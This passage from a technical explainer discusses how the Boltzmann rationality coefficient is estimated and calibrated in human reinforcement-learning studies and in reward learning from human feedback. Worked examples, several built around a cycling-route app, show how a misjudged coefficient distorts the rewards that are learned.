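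$$Q(k) \leftarrow Q(k) + \alpha\,\big(r - Q(k)\big)$$

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the value moves towards the latest reward. She then picks her next machine using the Boltzmann formula, with the learned values in place of the true rewards.

Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 2. The two machines start with equal values, so she picks the left one with probability 0.5. She picks it and wins. Its value rises to 0.5, so the probability that she picks it again is 0.731. She does, but this time she wins nothing. Its value falls to 0.25, and the probability that she switches to the right machine is 0.378. If she switches, the likelihood of her three choices is 0.5 × 0.731 × 0.378, or 0.138. Maximum likelihood fitting searches for the α and β that maximize this product over the whole record, which often has hundreds of choices.

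Using learned values lets researchers distinguish ignorance from carelessness. Someone who has never won on the better machine has no reason yet to prefer it. If they used the true payoffs instead, researchers would count that person's early plays of the worse machine as mistakes and underestimate β.

### Fast learning or reliable choice?

If both values start at zero, the log odds of repeating a choice after one win are α × β. They are therefore 1 for both a slow learner (α = 0.1, β = 10) and a fast learner (α = 0.5, β = 2). The table shows each learner's log odds of picking a machine after various results, if the other machine's value is still zero.

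| Results on the machine so far | Slow learner (α = 0.1, β = 10) | Fast learner (α = 0.5, β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One win | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One win, then nothing | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Two wins | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Ten wins | 6.5 | 2.0 |

After ten wins, the slow learner picks the other machine about once in 700 plays and the fast learner about once in eight. An observer can therefore tell them apart from a long record of plays, but may not be able to from a short one.

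*Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* (2022) used a task without random rewards, and the learning rate α and the softmax parameter β were so strongly correlated that the researchers couldn't estimate both. They set α to 0.06 for everyone, then repeated their model comparison at six values of α between 0.01 and 0.20. Fixing α is a reasonable way to compare the same people in two conditions, but the size of β then depends on the α the researchers picked. β has to be 20 times as large at α = 0.01 as at α = 0.20 to produce the same log odds after one win.

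### Checking and stabilising the estimates

Researchers can check in advance whether an experiment will separate the two parameters by simulating people with known values of α and β, fitting the model to the simulated choices, and comparing the estimates with the known values. Wilson and Collins ran this check, called parameter recovery, 1,000 times for the two slot machines, with 1,000 plays each time. The estimates were fairly good overall, and those of β were best when its true value was between 1 and 10.

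Large values of β are hard to recover because they lead to nearly identical behaviour. Once the learned values of two options have settled at 0.8 and 0.2, someone with a β of 10 picks the worse option two or three times in 1,000 plays, and someone with a β of 20 will probably never pick it. When β is very small, the learned values hardly affect a person's choices, so the choices contain little information about how the person learned those values.

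Wilson and Collins also recommend checking whether the recovered parameters are correlated with each other when the true ones were not, because such a correlation would reveal a trade-off between them. They call successful recovery a best-case scenario because the simulated people, unlike real people, follow the model exactly.

A prior can stabilise the fit by making extreme values less probable. For instance, if someone makes no mistakes, the maximum likelihood estimate of β can be infinite, but a prior keeps the estimate finite. *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning* (2021) simulated people with parameters drawn from distributions common in this field. The distribution for α is nearly flat between 0 and 1, and the one for β is a gamma distribution with a mean of 6 and only about a 3% probability of values above 20.

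In 2016, Gershman proposed basing such priors on data from earlier experiments. This assumes that α and β are properties of people rather than tasks. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022) questions that assumption. Researchers can instead estimate the prior from the other people in the same experiment. In *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* (2022), which used a task where the better option sometimes changed, estimates that used this kind of prior were far more reliable than maximum likelihood estimates.

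### Do people and monkeys choose by this rule?

Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006), in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, scanned the brains of 14 people while they chose among four slot machines for points that they could exchange for money. Each machine's average payoff drifted up or down over time, so people had to keep trying machines to find out which was best. The researchers compared three choice rules:

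- Under the ε-greedy rule, people usually pick the machine they think is best, and occasionally pick one at random.
- Under the softmax rule, which is the Boltzmann formula, they pick worse machines less often.
- Under the last rule, they follow softmax but add a bonus to machines whose payoff they are unsure about.

The choices gave strong evidence for softmax over ε-greedy, which supports the Boltzmann model's central assumption that worse mistakes are rarer. The comparison didn't include other rules with this property, such as Thurstone's normal noise, so it isn't evidence for the exponential in particular. The fitted bonus was negligible, so adding it didn't improve on plain softmax.

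The study also shows that an apparent mistake may be deliberate exploration. In about 36% of the choices that Daw and colleagues analysed, people picked a machine that the model did not rate as the best. Of the 14 participants, 11 said that they sometimes tried different machines to learn which was paying most. Two brain regions, one at the front of the prefrontal cortex and one in the parietal lobe, were more active during choices of lower-rated machines. Daw and colleagues interpret this as people overriding a tendency to take the best-looking option. Someone who deliberately tries an inferior-looking machine may be choosing well, but exploring lowers the fitted β just as carelessness would.

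Later work casts doubt on a constant β. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (2020) describes a study by Gershman in which people choosing between two machines tended to favour the one they knew less about, as the uncertainty bonus predicts. They also chose more randomly when they were more uncertain about the two machines overall, and a constant β can only average over these changes in randomness. The learning rule is also open to dispute. Daw and colleagues used a rule that tracks the uncertainty of each value, and in *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* (2020), models with such a rule consistently did better than models with the standard update on the same kind of task.

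Research on animals offers an alternative to the exponential rule. In *Dynamic Response-by-Response Models of Matching Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys*, Lau and Glimcher (2005) had two monkeys choose repeatedly between two options, and occasionally changed the frequency or size of the rewards without signaling the change. Once the monkeys had adjusted, the generalized matching law described their choices well. Under this law, the ratio of choices between the two options is proportional to a power of the ratio of their rewards.

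The matching law has the form of Luce's ratios, but v is a power of the reward instead of an exponential. Suppose a monkey chooses between one drop of juice and two, and picks the two drops twice as often. If researchers doubled both amounts, the matching law would still predict odds of 2 to 1, while the Boltzmann formula with the same β would predict 4 to 1 because the difference in reward would have doubled. Researchers can't distinguish the two rules from choices at one reward level, so a good fit there is little evidence of how choices would change if the rewards were larger.

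Monkeys and rodents in such experiments tend to return to options that have rewarded them, but they also have a general tendency to switch away from the option they chose last. The standard model does not account for this second tendency.

### What ends up in β?

When a model leaves out something that affects people's choices, the estimate of β changes to compensate, as it did in the inverse-planning experiments. Suppose someone has learned that two machines are worth 0.8 and 0.2. The table shows the β researchers would infer from how often she picks the better machine if their model left out one other feature of her behaviour.

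| Feature the model leaves out | Actual β | Inferred β |
|---|---|---|
| She likes the left-hand machine, as if it were worth 0.3 more | 5 | 3.7 |
| She picks at random on 10% of plays | 5 | 3.8 |
| She picks at random on 10% of plays | 20 | 4.9 |
| Habit adds 0.9 to the log odds of the better machine | 3 | 4.5 |
| Habit adds 0.9 to the log odds of the worse machine | 3 | 1.5 |

The first row assumes that the better machine is on the left half the time. Wilson and Collins simulated people with this kind of side preference playing ten pairs of machines for 50 plays each. Adding the preference to the fitted model made the estimates of α and β much more accurate.

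Random picks, or lapses, matter most for people who are otherwise reliable. Someone who lapses on 10% of plays can't pick the better of two machines more than 95% of the time, however high her β is. Adding a lapse rate to the model therefore raises the estimate of β, sometimes by a lot. β then describes only the choices she paid attention to.

Adding a tendency to repeat choices to the model can raise or lower the estimate of β. While one machine stays better, habit and reward both favour choosing it, so fitting a model without habit attributes all of a person's consistency to β and makes the estimate too high. Just after the machines switch, habit favours the worse one, and the same model treats her repeated choices as noise, which lowers the estimate.

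Researchers can easily miss such a habit. Wilson and Collins simulated people who learned from rewards and also repeated their choices. When β could be very low, a standard test that penalises extra parameters identified the correct model only 30% of the time. They also describe an example by Palminteri and colleagues in which a simulated learner tends to repeat its choices. A model that repeats earlier choices and ignores rewards fits these data better than one that reacts to the last reward, but it cannot adapt when the better option changes. Wilson and Collins therefore advise researchers to simulate behaviour from the fitted model and check that it reproduces the main patterns in the data, instead of relying on the fit alone.

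Errors can also arise while the person is learning. Suppose she always picks the machine she remembers as having the higher value, but the difference she remembers fluctuates around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3. She will pick the better machine 97.7% of the time, and researchers who assume that she learns perfectly will infer a β of about 6.3, even though her choices follow her memory exactly. Findling and colleagues argued in 2019 that much of what looks like noise in choice is noise in learning.

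The distinction matters because a learning error persists. If the player misjudges one result, her next several choices may all be wrong in the same direction. The Boltzmann formula treats errors on different plays as independent, so an observer who multiplied the likelihoods of those choices would become too confident that she preferred the wrong machine.

*Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (2023) estimated noise in learning and noise in choice separately in three conditions. In one condition, people learned more precisely but chose more variably than in the other two. A single β would have combined these opposite changes.

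The review *Noise in Cognition* (2025) describes an experiment in which people combined several visual cues to work out the right answer. Noise in the calculation explained almost all of their departures from ideal performance, and noise in the response explained little. The review adds that such inefficiencies could also come from deterministic calculations, in which case they wouldn't be random.

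### Is β a personal trait?

If β were a fixed property of a person, she should have a similar β in different tasks. Eckstein and colleagues tested this with 291 people aged 8 to 30, who each did three tasks:

- In the butterfly task, they learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. A correct answer earned a reward 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time.
- In the box task, one of two boxes contained a gold coin 75% of the time and the other was always empty. The boxes switched roles without warning.
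- In the memory task, they learned which of three buttons to press for each of two to five items, and only correct answers earned a reward.

Eckstein and colleagues found that parameters varied more between tasks than between people doing the same task. The average of 1/β was 0.095 in the butterfly task and 0.33 in the box task, or β values of about 10.5 and 3. Noise in the memory task's model was on a different scale.

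The average learning rate for rewards, α, moved in the opposite direction, from 0.22 in the butterfly task to 0.77 in the box task. The product α × β, calculated from these averages, is about 2.3 in both. A single reward therefore had a similar immediate effect on people's choices in the two tasks, although someone looking only at β would conclude that people were far less reliable in the box task. The fitting method doesn't seem to have created these differences in α and β, because they didn't appear when Eckstein and colleagues fitted simulated people who had the same parameters in every task.

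How noisy people's choices were relative to other people's carried over a little better between tasks. After allowing for age, someone whose choices were one standard deviation noisier than average in the butterfly task was about 0.28 standard deviations noisier than average in the box task and 0.19 in the memory task. Noise in the box task didn't predict noise in the memory task.

People whose choices were noisier also tended to miss more trials and respond more slowly. Some of the overlap between tasks may therefore reflect how engaged people were during the session rather than a lasting difference in how reliably they act on their preferences.

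Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, also tested stability over time. They gave 548 adults five online tasks, including a series of gambles and a game with four doors whose payoffs drifted, and retested 115 of them two weeks later. The correlation between the two sessions averaged 0.43 across all the parameters in their models, and 0.64 when they fitted both sessions together, which allows for measurement error. These averages cover learning rates and attitudes to risk as well as β.

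Parameters that play the role of β were the only group of similar parameters that correlated across tasks, and the correlations were weak. The strongest was 0.23, or 0.35 after allowing for measurement error, which is still only moderate. Grouping the parameters by what they were meant to measure described the retest data no better than grouping them by task.

Differences between age groups are more consistent. In Eckstein and colleagues' tasks, the noise in people's choices fell from childhood to early adulthood and then levelled off. Nussenbaum and Hartley found a similar trend in their 2019 review of developmental studies, and another review, *Expecting the unexpected* (2023), lists β among the parameters that differ most consistently with age.

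A higher β in adults could mean that they choose more carefully, but *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* (2020) points out that it could also mean that they explore less or that the model describes them better. In that study, different learning models best fitted the adults and the adolescents, so their values of β are hard to compare.

Exploration and noise can change in opposite directions. *Age-dependent predictors of effective reinforcement motor learning across childhood* (2025) studied 385 people from the age of three to adulthood, who moved a cartoon penguin across a screen to earn a short video clip. Older participants varied their movements more after a failure but were less noisy overall. Children aged three to eight learned poorly when they could move the penguin anywhere along a line and rewards were uncertain. They learned about as well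 as adults when the targets were separate and the rewards predictable, so measuring their reliability only in the original task would have underestimated their ability.

These results give little reason for a preference-learning system to carry a person's β over from one task to another. Suppose a cycling app measures a woman's β in a paid game, and β in the game has a correlation of 0.35 with β on the road, matching the strongest link that Pike and colleagues found. Using her result from the game would reduce the typical error in predicting her β on the road by only about 6%, compared with assuming that she is an average cyclist. The prediction would also require the average β for cyclists on the road, which the game doesn't measure.

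## How is the rationality coefficient set or estimated?

β varies so much between tasks that researchers can't simply reuse a value from a psychology experiment in a preference-learning system. They set β to 1, tune it by hand, or estimate it from people's answers.

### Leaving β at 1 or tuning it by hand

Setting β to 1 requires no data. Ghosal and colleagues list guided cost learning and Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work among the methods that do this by leaving β out. Fixing β at 1 does no harm if everyone is equally reliable and the learned reward can absorb the true β.

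Setting β to 1 is a real assumption when the rewards cannot be freely rescaled. The cycling app, for example, has only two hypotheses, quiet and speed, and its rewards are fixed at 2, 1 and 0. At β = 1, it predicts that the cyclist will take her worst route on 9% of rides, however often she actually takes it.

A prior on the rewards has a similar effect. Suppose the app's prior for each reward weight is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Choices depend only on β times each weight, which has standard deviation βσ, so doubling β has the same effect on the predictions as doubling σ.

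A researcher who tries several values of β and keeps the one that best predicts new choices is also tuning the prior, so that value may predict well without measuring anyone's reliability. She could instead keep the value that produces the best behaviour in the trained system, but someone has to judge that behaviour, and the same value may not suit the next task.

### Calibrating on a known reward

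In calibration, the researcher sets the reward and counts the person's mistakes. Suppose someone answers n questions, each with a reward gap of Δ between the two options, and picks the better option k times. The β that makes these answers most probable, and its approximate standard error, are

$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{\Delta}\ln\frac{k}{n-k}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\Delta\sqrt{n\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}}$$

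where p̂ = k/n. With a gap of 1 and 73 correct answers out of 100, the estimate is ln(0.73/0.27), or 0.99, with a standard error of about 0.23. The true β could plausibly be anywhere between 0.55 and 1.44. If the gap were 2, the same answers would give an estimate of 0.50.

With 100 correct answers out of 100, the estimate is infinite. The researcher has learned only that β is probably not low, since someone with a β below 3.5 would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score at a gap of 1. A prior makes the estimate finite but also largely determines it. With an exponential prior, the most probable β is 4.6 if the prior's mean is 1, and 6.9 if its mean is 10.

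Harder questions would help more. For someone with a β of 1, the standard error of the estimate after 100 questions is smallest, at 0.15, when the gap is about 2.4 and she is right 92% of the time. At a gap of 0.2 she is almost guessing, and the standard error is 1.0. At a gap of 6 she has a 78% chance of a perfect score. The researcher doesn't know β in advance, so it makes sense to use a range of gaps. Varying the gap also tests the formula, because the log odds of a correct answer should grow in proportion to it.

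When there are more than two options, the best estimate is the β at which the formula predicts the person's actual average reward. Suppose a researcher asks a cyclist to treat three routes as worth 2, 1 and 0 points, and the cyclist picks them 67, 24 and 9 times. Her average is 1.58 points, which gives a β of 1.01 with a standard error of 0.15.

Ghosal and colleagues calibrated β with 20 pieces of feedback, five for each of four reward functions. If a person chose the better of two options 73% of the time when their rewards differed by 1, β would be about 1, and 20 such comparisons would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.5. Demonstrations can be more informative because each one contains many choices.

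Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a researcher can get someone to adopt a given reward function. If the researcher tells a cyclist to care only about speed, but she still favours quiet streets, she will look less reliable than she is. She may also be more careful in the calibration task than on her way to work.

A β value also carries over only if reward is measured in the same units. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) simulates a vaccine trial in which three kinds of COVID-19 test replace human annotators. It treats a test's sensitivity, the share of infections it detects, as the probability that the test "prefers" a healthy patient to an infected one. The β values given are 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a PCR test. If the reward gap between the two patients is one unit, these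 correspond to sensitivities of 59%, 79% and 93%.

But in the simulated trial, a patient with no symptoms scores 8 and one with a fever scores 0.5. Unless the simulation rescales these scores, the survey's comparison of those two patients would be right 94% of the time with a β of 0.36.

### Estimating β and the reward together

A researcher who can't calibrate β can infer it and the reward from the same choices. Ghosal and colleagues suggest estimating β by averaging over the possible reward functions. Suppose the cycling app starts with the quiet and speed hypotheses and three possible values of β (0.5, 1 and 3), with all six combinations equally likely. It then records four river rides and one main-road ride.

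| β | Probability with quiet | Probability with speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.543 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.000 |

The main-road ride makes a β of 3 unlikely, because someone that reliable would hardly ever take her worst route. The total probability of the quiet hypothesis is 0.980, compared with 0.998 when the app assumes β = 1. It is lower because the app now allows that the cyclist may be careless and the river rides may have been partly luck.

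This works because both hypotheses fix the size of the rewards. If the app can learn any reward function, it needs a convention for the scale, such as giving the worst route 0 and the best route 1. Under that convention, the app would infer a reward of 0.5 for the back streets and a β of 2 for a cyclist who takes the three routes with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. This β combines reliability with strength of feeling, as it does when a researcher fixes the weight of one feature.

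Fixing only the zero point of the rewards isn't enough to determine β, because their scale stays open. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, require the rewards of all the actions to add up to a given number, which doesn't fix the scale, and their method for recovering the rewards takes β as given.

Joint estimation can also make people look too reliable. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, then for any answers to d comparisons, some set of weights agrees with every answer, provided that the comparisons' feature differences are linearly independent. The best-fitting β is then infinite, even if the person tossed a coin for every answer. A neural network can fit far more answers perfectly. Averaging over reward functions reduces this problem, and so does estimating β from answers held out when fitting the reward.

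### Asking the same question twice

Another way to measure consistency is to repeat questions, which doesn't require the researcher to know the right answers. If someone picks the better option with probability p each time, and her two answers are independent, the probability that they agree is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Someone who agrees with herself 68% of the time therefore picks the better option 80% of the time. Her log odds of picking it are ln 4, or about 1.39, which equals β times the reward gap between the two options. To find β, the researcher still needs to know the gap or choose a scale for the rewards.

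This method takes about twice as many answers as calibration. At this level of consistency, asking 100 questions twice each (200 answers) gives a standard error of 0.24 for the log odds, while calibration gives 0.25 with 100 answers to questions whose right answers are known.

The equation has a second solution, in which she picks the better option only 20% of the time. Someone who picks the better option 20% of the time repeats her choices as often as someone who picks it 80% of the time, so self-agreement can't detect a bias.

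People also look more reliable when they remember their earlier answers. If someone with a self-agreement rate of 68% instead remembers and repeats her first answer to a quarter of the questions, the rate rises to 76%, and the estimated log odds rise from 1.39 to 1.82. Spacing out the repeats or changing the order of the options might reduce this effect.

Mixing easy and hard questions also inflates the estimate. Suppose a person always answers half the questions correctly because they are easy, and guesses at random between two options on the other half. She is right 75% of the time. If asked each question twice, she would give the same answer both times for 75% of the questions, which the formula would convert into an accuracy of 85%. Researchers can avoid this error by repeating each question many times or by modelling its difficulty.

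### Why one β doesn't fit a mixed group

A single β fits even less well when the answers come from many people. Suppose all the annotators share the same reward function, but half are careful, with β = 4, and half are careless, with β = 0.25. The table shows how often each half picks the better option, and what a researcher would see after pooling the answers.

| Reward gap | Careful half | Careless half | Pooled | Pooled log odds | β implied by pooled answers |
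|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.731 | 0.516 | 0.623 | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.562 | 0.772 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0.811 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.866 | 1.86 | 0.47 |

Under the Boltzmann formula, doubling the gap from 1 to 2 should double the log odds of a correct answer from 1.22 to 2.44. In the pooled answers they rise only to 1.46, because the careful half is already almost always right at a gap of 1 and the careless half improves slowly. If these annotators compared three routes worth 2, 1 and 0 points, with each pair shown equally often, the best single β would be 0.93. The formula would then predict 72% correct answers at a gap of 1 and 87% at a gap of 2, but the true figures are 77% and 81%.

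Freedman and colleagues cite a proof by Shirali and colleagues that no single Boltzmann model can represent a mixture of Boltzmann choosers. They also note that three well-known language-model projects assumed a single annotator, even though the projects' annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

In the table, the pooled answers still favour the better option at every gap, so a system could at least rank the options correctly. That ranking may be wrong when different people answer different questions. Suppose the careful annotators compare cycling routes that differ by one hill, which lowers a route's value by half a point, and the careless ones compare routes that differ by a stretch of heavy traffic, which lowers it by two points. The log odds of avoiding the hill are 4 × 0.5 = 2, and those of avoiding the traffic are 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. An app that assumes a single β will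 estimate that the hill is four times as bad as the traffic, when the traffic is actually four times as bad as the hill, and will send cyclists through traffic to avoid the hill.

### A coefficient for each annotator

The obvious remedy is to give each annotator m a separate coefficient β_m. If the annotators share a reward function, a system can learn the rewards and the coefficients together by maximizing the sum, over all answers, of

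$$\ln\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta_m\,(r(a)-r(b))\big)}$$

where a is the option that annotator m preferred to b. One annotator's coefficient has to be set to 1 to fix the scale. The system can then alternate between two steps. It fits the rewards with the coefficients held fixed, which gives more weight to the reliable annotators. It then calibrates each annotator as though the current rewards were the true ones.

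*Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) proposes an algorithm for this kind of joint estimation and reports that it identifies the ratios between annotators' coefficients without calibration data, provided the annotators share the same rewards. In the paper's tests, people advised an agent on which actions to take, and the agent used the learned rewards to decide how to behave. Allowing for different levels of reliability gave better results than assuming everyone was equally reliable.

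If researchers ask every annotator about the same pair of options, they can find the ratios between the annotators' β values without learning the rewards of other options. Freedman and colleagues tested this on simulated annotators with β values of 0.01 and 1, rescaling the estimates so that the larger one equalled 1. They call the estimates accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.061. The square root of that error is about 0.25, or 25 times the smaller coefficient, so the procedure may show which annotator is guessing but gives little information about how close to guessing she is.

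Fitting a separate coefficient for each annotator can also hide disagreement. Suppose nine annotators prefer short answers and a tenth, who is just as consistent, prefers long ones. If the system assumes a shared reward function and non-negative coefficients, the best-fitting β for the tenth is zero, so the system ignores her answers. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated reliability could be correlated with seniority, education or cultural background, and that a system might then consult some groups too rarely. Fitting a separate reward function for each annotator could reveal a difference in taste, but would require many more answers from each person.

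### Whom should a system ask?

A system can use each annotator's β to decide whom to ask. The most reliable annotator isn't always the best choice, because mistakes help to reveal the size of a preference. Suppose the river path is better than the back streets by either 1 or 3 points, and the system has to work out which. An annotator with a β of 4 would pick the river path 98% of the time if the gap is 1 point and over 99.99% of the time if it is 3. For an annotator with a β of 1, the figures are 73% and 95%, so the system would need fewer of her answers to tell the two gaps apart.

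*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 21 simulated annotators whose coefficients ranged from 0 to 4. The annotators compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. Before each of 100 questions, the system chose the annotator whose answer it expected to most improve its reward estimate.

This produced more accurate rewards than always asking the most reliable annotator, always asking an annotator with β = 1, or choosing at random. The system queried reliable annotators first to determine which features were good or bad, then less reliable ones to determine how much each feature mattered.

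Barnett and colleagues gave the system the true coefficients. Wrong coefficients would distort its estimates of the reward gaps. If an annotator's β is 1 but the system uses 2, it will infer a gap of 1.5 points instead of 3 from her 95% preference for the river path.

An annotator can also be too careless to be useful. Freedman and colleagues describe a system that recommends research papers and can consult three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. They note that the mistakes of the professor with β = 0.01 can be more informative than the near-perfect answers of the professor with β = 50. In their example, the best recommendation depends on whether papers on applications are 1 or 3 points more relevant than papers on benchmarks. The professor with β = 0.01 would prefer the application papers 50.25% of the time in the first case and 50.75% in the second. That difference would reach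 two standard errors only after about 40,000 answers.

### Coefficients for expertise and for different situations

A person may be reliable about some things and not others. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) make β depend on the question. β is highest in each simulated annotator's speciality and falls as the two clips she compares get further from it. If the clips come from different specialities, there may be no annotator who can compare them reliably.

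In one experiment, agents learned to make a simulated figure walk and to balance a pole on a cart, using feedback from four annotators. Asking the annotator with the highest β for each question, instead of a random one, raised the average final score from 259 to 890 for walking and from 396 to 756 for balancing. There were only five runs of each kind, and the balancing scores varied so much that the improvement in balancing is less than two standard errors.

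The system also scored slightly higher on walking (950) when its queries paired similar clips, which a single specialist could judge. But its balancing score fell from 756 to 580, possibly because comparisons of similar clips often provide little information.

The system used the true β values, so these results show how valuable it could be to know people's expertise, but not how to estimate it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest inferring expertise from how much someone's answers to similar questions vary, which is a looser version of asking the same question twice. They say their early attempts suggest that estimating expertise will be difficult.

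Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets β depend on the state the person is in. The probability of a trajectory becomes

$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{s\in\xi}\beta(s)\,r(s)\Big)$$

Here β(s) multiplies the reward of being in state s, not the value of the choice the person makes there. Suppose a cyclist finds one junction confusing and often takes the wrong exit. If passing through the junction has a reward of zero, changing β there does not change her predicted route. To model her mistakes, β(s) would have to multiply the Q-values of the exits.

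Separating β from reward is also harder when β depends on the state. In Lerner's model, both are weighted sums of the same state features. With only one person's data, swapping the two sets of weights leaves every prediction unchanged, so one can't tell from the data which set is the reward. Lerner therefore assumes that several people share a reward function but differ in the states where they choose reliably.

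In a small grid world, Lerner recovered the weights of simulated people who followed the model, but did not compile systematic results. He also planned tests on recordings of 88 people playing the cooking game Overcooked, but did not run them.

Adding people helps only because the model restricts how β can vary. If β could take any value in each state, we could double a state's reward and halve everyone's β there without changing any prediction. For example, cyclists who all fail to notice potholes would choose the same routes as cyclists who notice them and don't mind.

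## What goes wrong when the assumed coefficient is wrong?

A wrong β is harmless when the learned reward can be rescaled to compensate. If an app assumes β = 2 for a cyclist whose β is really 1, it will learn values of 1, 0.5 and 0 for her three routes instead of 2, 1 and 0, and will still recommend the river path. The error matters when a fixed scale, a prior or a second kind of feedback prevents this rescaling, or when the app uses β to decide what to ask.

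The app can still learn the best action when the model has even larger errors. Suppose it uses optimal-Q scoring, with unlimited data on the cyclist's choices at every junction and no restrictions on the reward. Whatever positive β it assumes, it will fit Q-values that rank the turns at each junction by how often she takes them. It therefore learns the best turn if she takes that turn more often than any other, even if her mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. A cyclist who turns at random one time in ten and otherwise takes the best turn meets this condition. As in the Linda problem, no value of β helps if she usually takes the wrong exit. The result also applies only to the roads where the app observed her, because many reward functions fit her choices there and can imply different best routes in another city.

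### When the reward can't absorb the error

Suppose the app fixes the scale by requiring the squares of the reward weights to add up to one. The cyclist's true weights are 0.8 for quiet and 0.6 for scenery, and her β is 1. The app asks her to compare routes that differ by one unit of quiet and have the same scenery, and she picks the quieter one 69% of the time. If the app assumes β = 3, it infers a weight of only 0.27 on quiet. If it also assumes that the weight on scenery is positive, that weight must be 0.96 for the squares to add up to one, although none of her answers were about scenery. The app would then choose a noisy road with a view over a quiet road without one, though she would prefer the quiet road.

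An app that assumed β = 0.5 would make the opposite error. Even with a weight of 1 on quiet, it would predict that she picks the quieter route only 62% of the time, so it would infer weights of 1 for quiet and 0 for scenery.

With few answers, a wrong β also changes how much weight the app gives them. Suppose the river path is worth 2 points if the cyclist likes quiet and 0 if she likes speed, the main road is worth the reverse, and the back streets are worth 1.5 either way. The app starts by treating the two preferences as equally likely, asks her five times to choose between the river path and the main road, and then picks the one of the three routes with the highest expected reward.

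| Her β | Assumed β | What the app does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Always picks the back streets | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | Follows the majority of her answers | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1 | Follows the majority of her answers | 1.97 |
| 1 | 0.1 | Always picks the back streets | 1.50 |

Without asking anything, the app would pick the back streets and earn 1.5 points. When it overestimates β, it does worse than if it had ignored her, because it relies on answers that are close to random. It loses more in this example when it underestimates β, 0.47 points compared with 0.31, but only because it fails to use good information.

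Combining two kinds of feedback causes the same problem as combining a mixed group of annotators. If the cyclist's β is 0.25 for rides and 4 for comparisons, but the app assumes β = 1 for both, it will underestimate the importance of a feature it learns about only from her rides by a factor of 16, relative to a feature it learns about only from comparisons.

### Fitted and default coefficients in a gridworld

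Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong β in a ten-by-ten grid of cells in four colours. A reward function gave each colour a value, and the four squared values added up to one, so the reward's scale couldn't compensate for an error in β. Each move had a one-in-ten chance of going astray. The robot considered 1,000 possible reward functions and received five pieces of feedback, which were demonstrations, comparisons or decisions about when to stop it.

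The researchers compared three robots by their normalized regret, which is 0 if a robot behaves as well as possible and 1 if it does no better than moving at random. One robot used a β fitted to calibration data, another always used β = 1, and the third was given the true β. When the simulated people were very noisy, the robot with the fitted β had much lower regret than the one that used β = 1, and did about as well as the one given the true value.

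When people were more reliable than the default of β = 1 assumes, using the default did little harm to the robot's behaviour but made the learned colour values less accurate. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to the fact that rewards that differ by a constant can lead to the same behaviour. They recommend that designers who can't estimate β accurately err on the low side.

### Is a low coefficient always the safer guess?

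Ghosal and colleagues support this advice with three propositions, and the first is wrong as they state it. They claim there that if a person always chooses the best option, the true reward function is a maximum likelihood estimate at any assumed β. In the proof, they maximize only the numerator of the Boltzmann formula and drop the denominator, which also depends on the reward.

If the assumed β is too low, a person who always chooses the best option is more consistent than the model predicts, and the robot may infer gaps in reward that are too large. Suppose two options have true rewards of 1 and 0.5, and a rival reward function assigns them 1 and 0. The person picks the first option, which is best under both. At β = 1, the probability of that choice is 0.62 under the true rewards and 0.73 under the rival, so the rival fits better. If the two reward functions start out equally likely, ten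 such choices bring the odds in favour of the rival to about 5 to 1.

The two reward functions agree on the best option here, so the robot would still choose well. But underestimating β can also lead to bad choices. Suppose a cyclist's true weights are 0.6 for quiet and 0.8 for speed, and she always picks the better route. She compares 90 pairs of routes that differ by one unit of quiet and ten pairs that differ by one unit of speed. With β = 1 and weights whose squares add up to one, the best fit is 0.98 for quiet and 0.18 for speed, which is about 4,500 times as probable as the true weights. An app using the fitted weights would recommend a route that was one unit quieter over one that was one unit faster, although she would prefer the faster one.

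The weights are wrong because they reflect how often the app asked about each feature. An app that correctly assumed perfect choice would infer that she likes both quiet and speed, but would have no evidence about which matters more to her.

The same example contradicts the second proposition, that the robot becomes more confident as the assumed β increases. At β = 1 the app puts almost all its probability on the wrong weights, and at very large β it gives all positive weights equal probability. The published proof compares β = 0 with the limit of very large β, where the robot rules out any reward function under which the person made a mistake. It doesn't show that confidence rises steadily in between.

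The third proposition provides better support for the advice. It places a limit on the likelihood of the true reward after a mistake, and that limit shrinks exponentially as β increases. But the likelihood itself may rise before it falls. If someone picks the second-best of 12 routes, with one route a point better and ten a point worse, the likelihood of the true reward is 0.083 at β = 0, 0.137 at β = 1.15 and 0.046 at β = 3. A low β is therefore a reasonable precaution against mistakes, but it does not always protect against learning the wrong reward.

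### What if people are biased?

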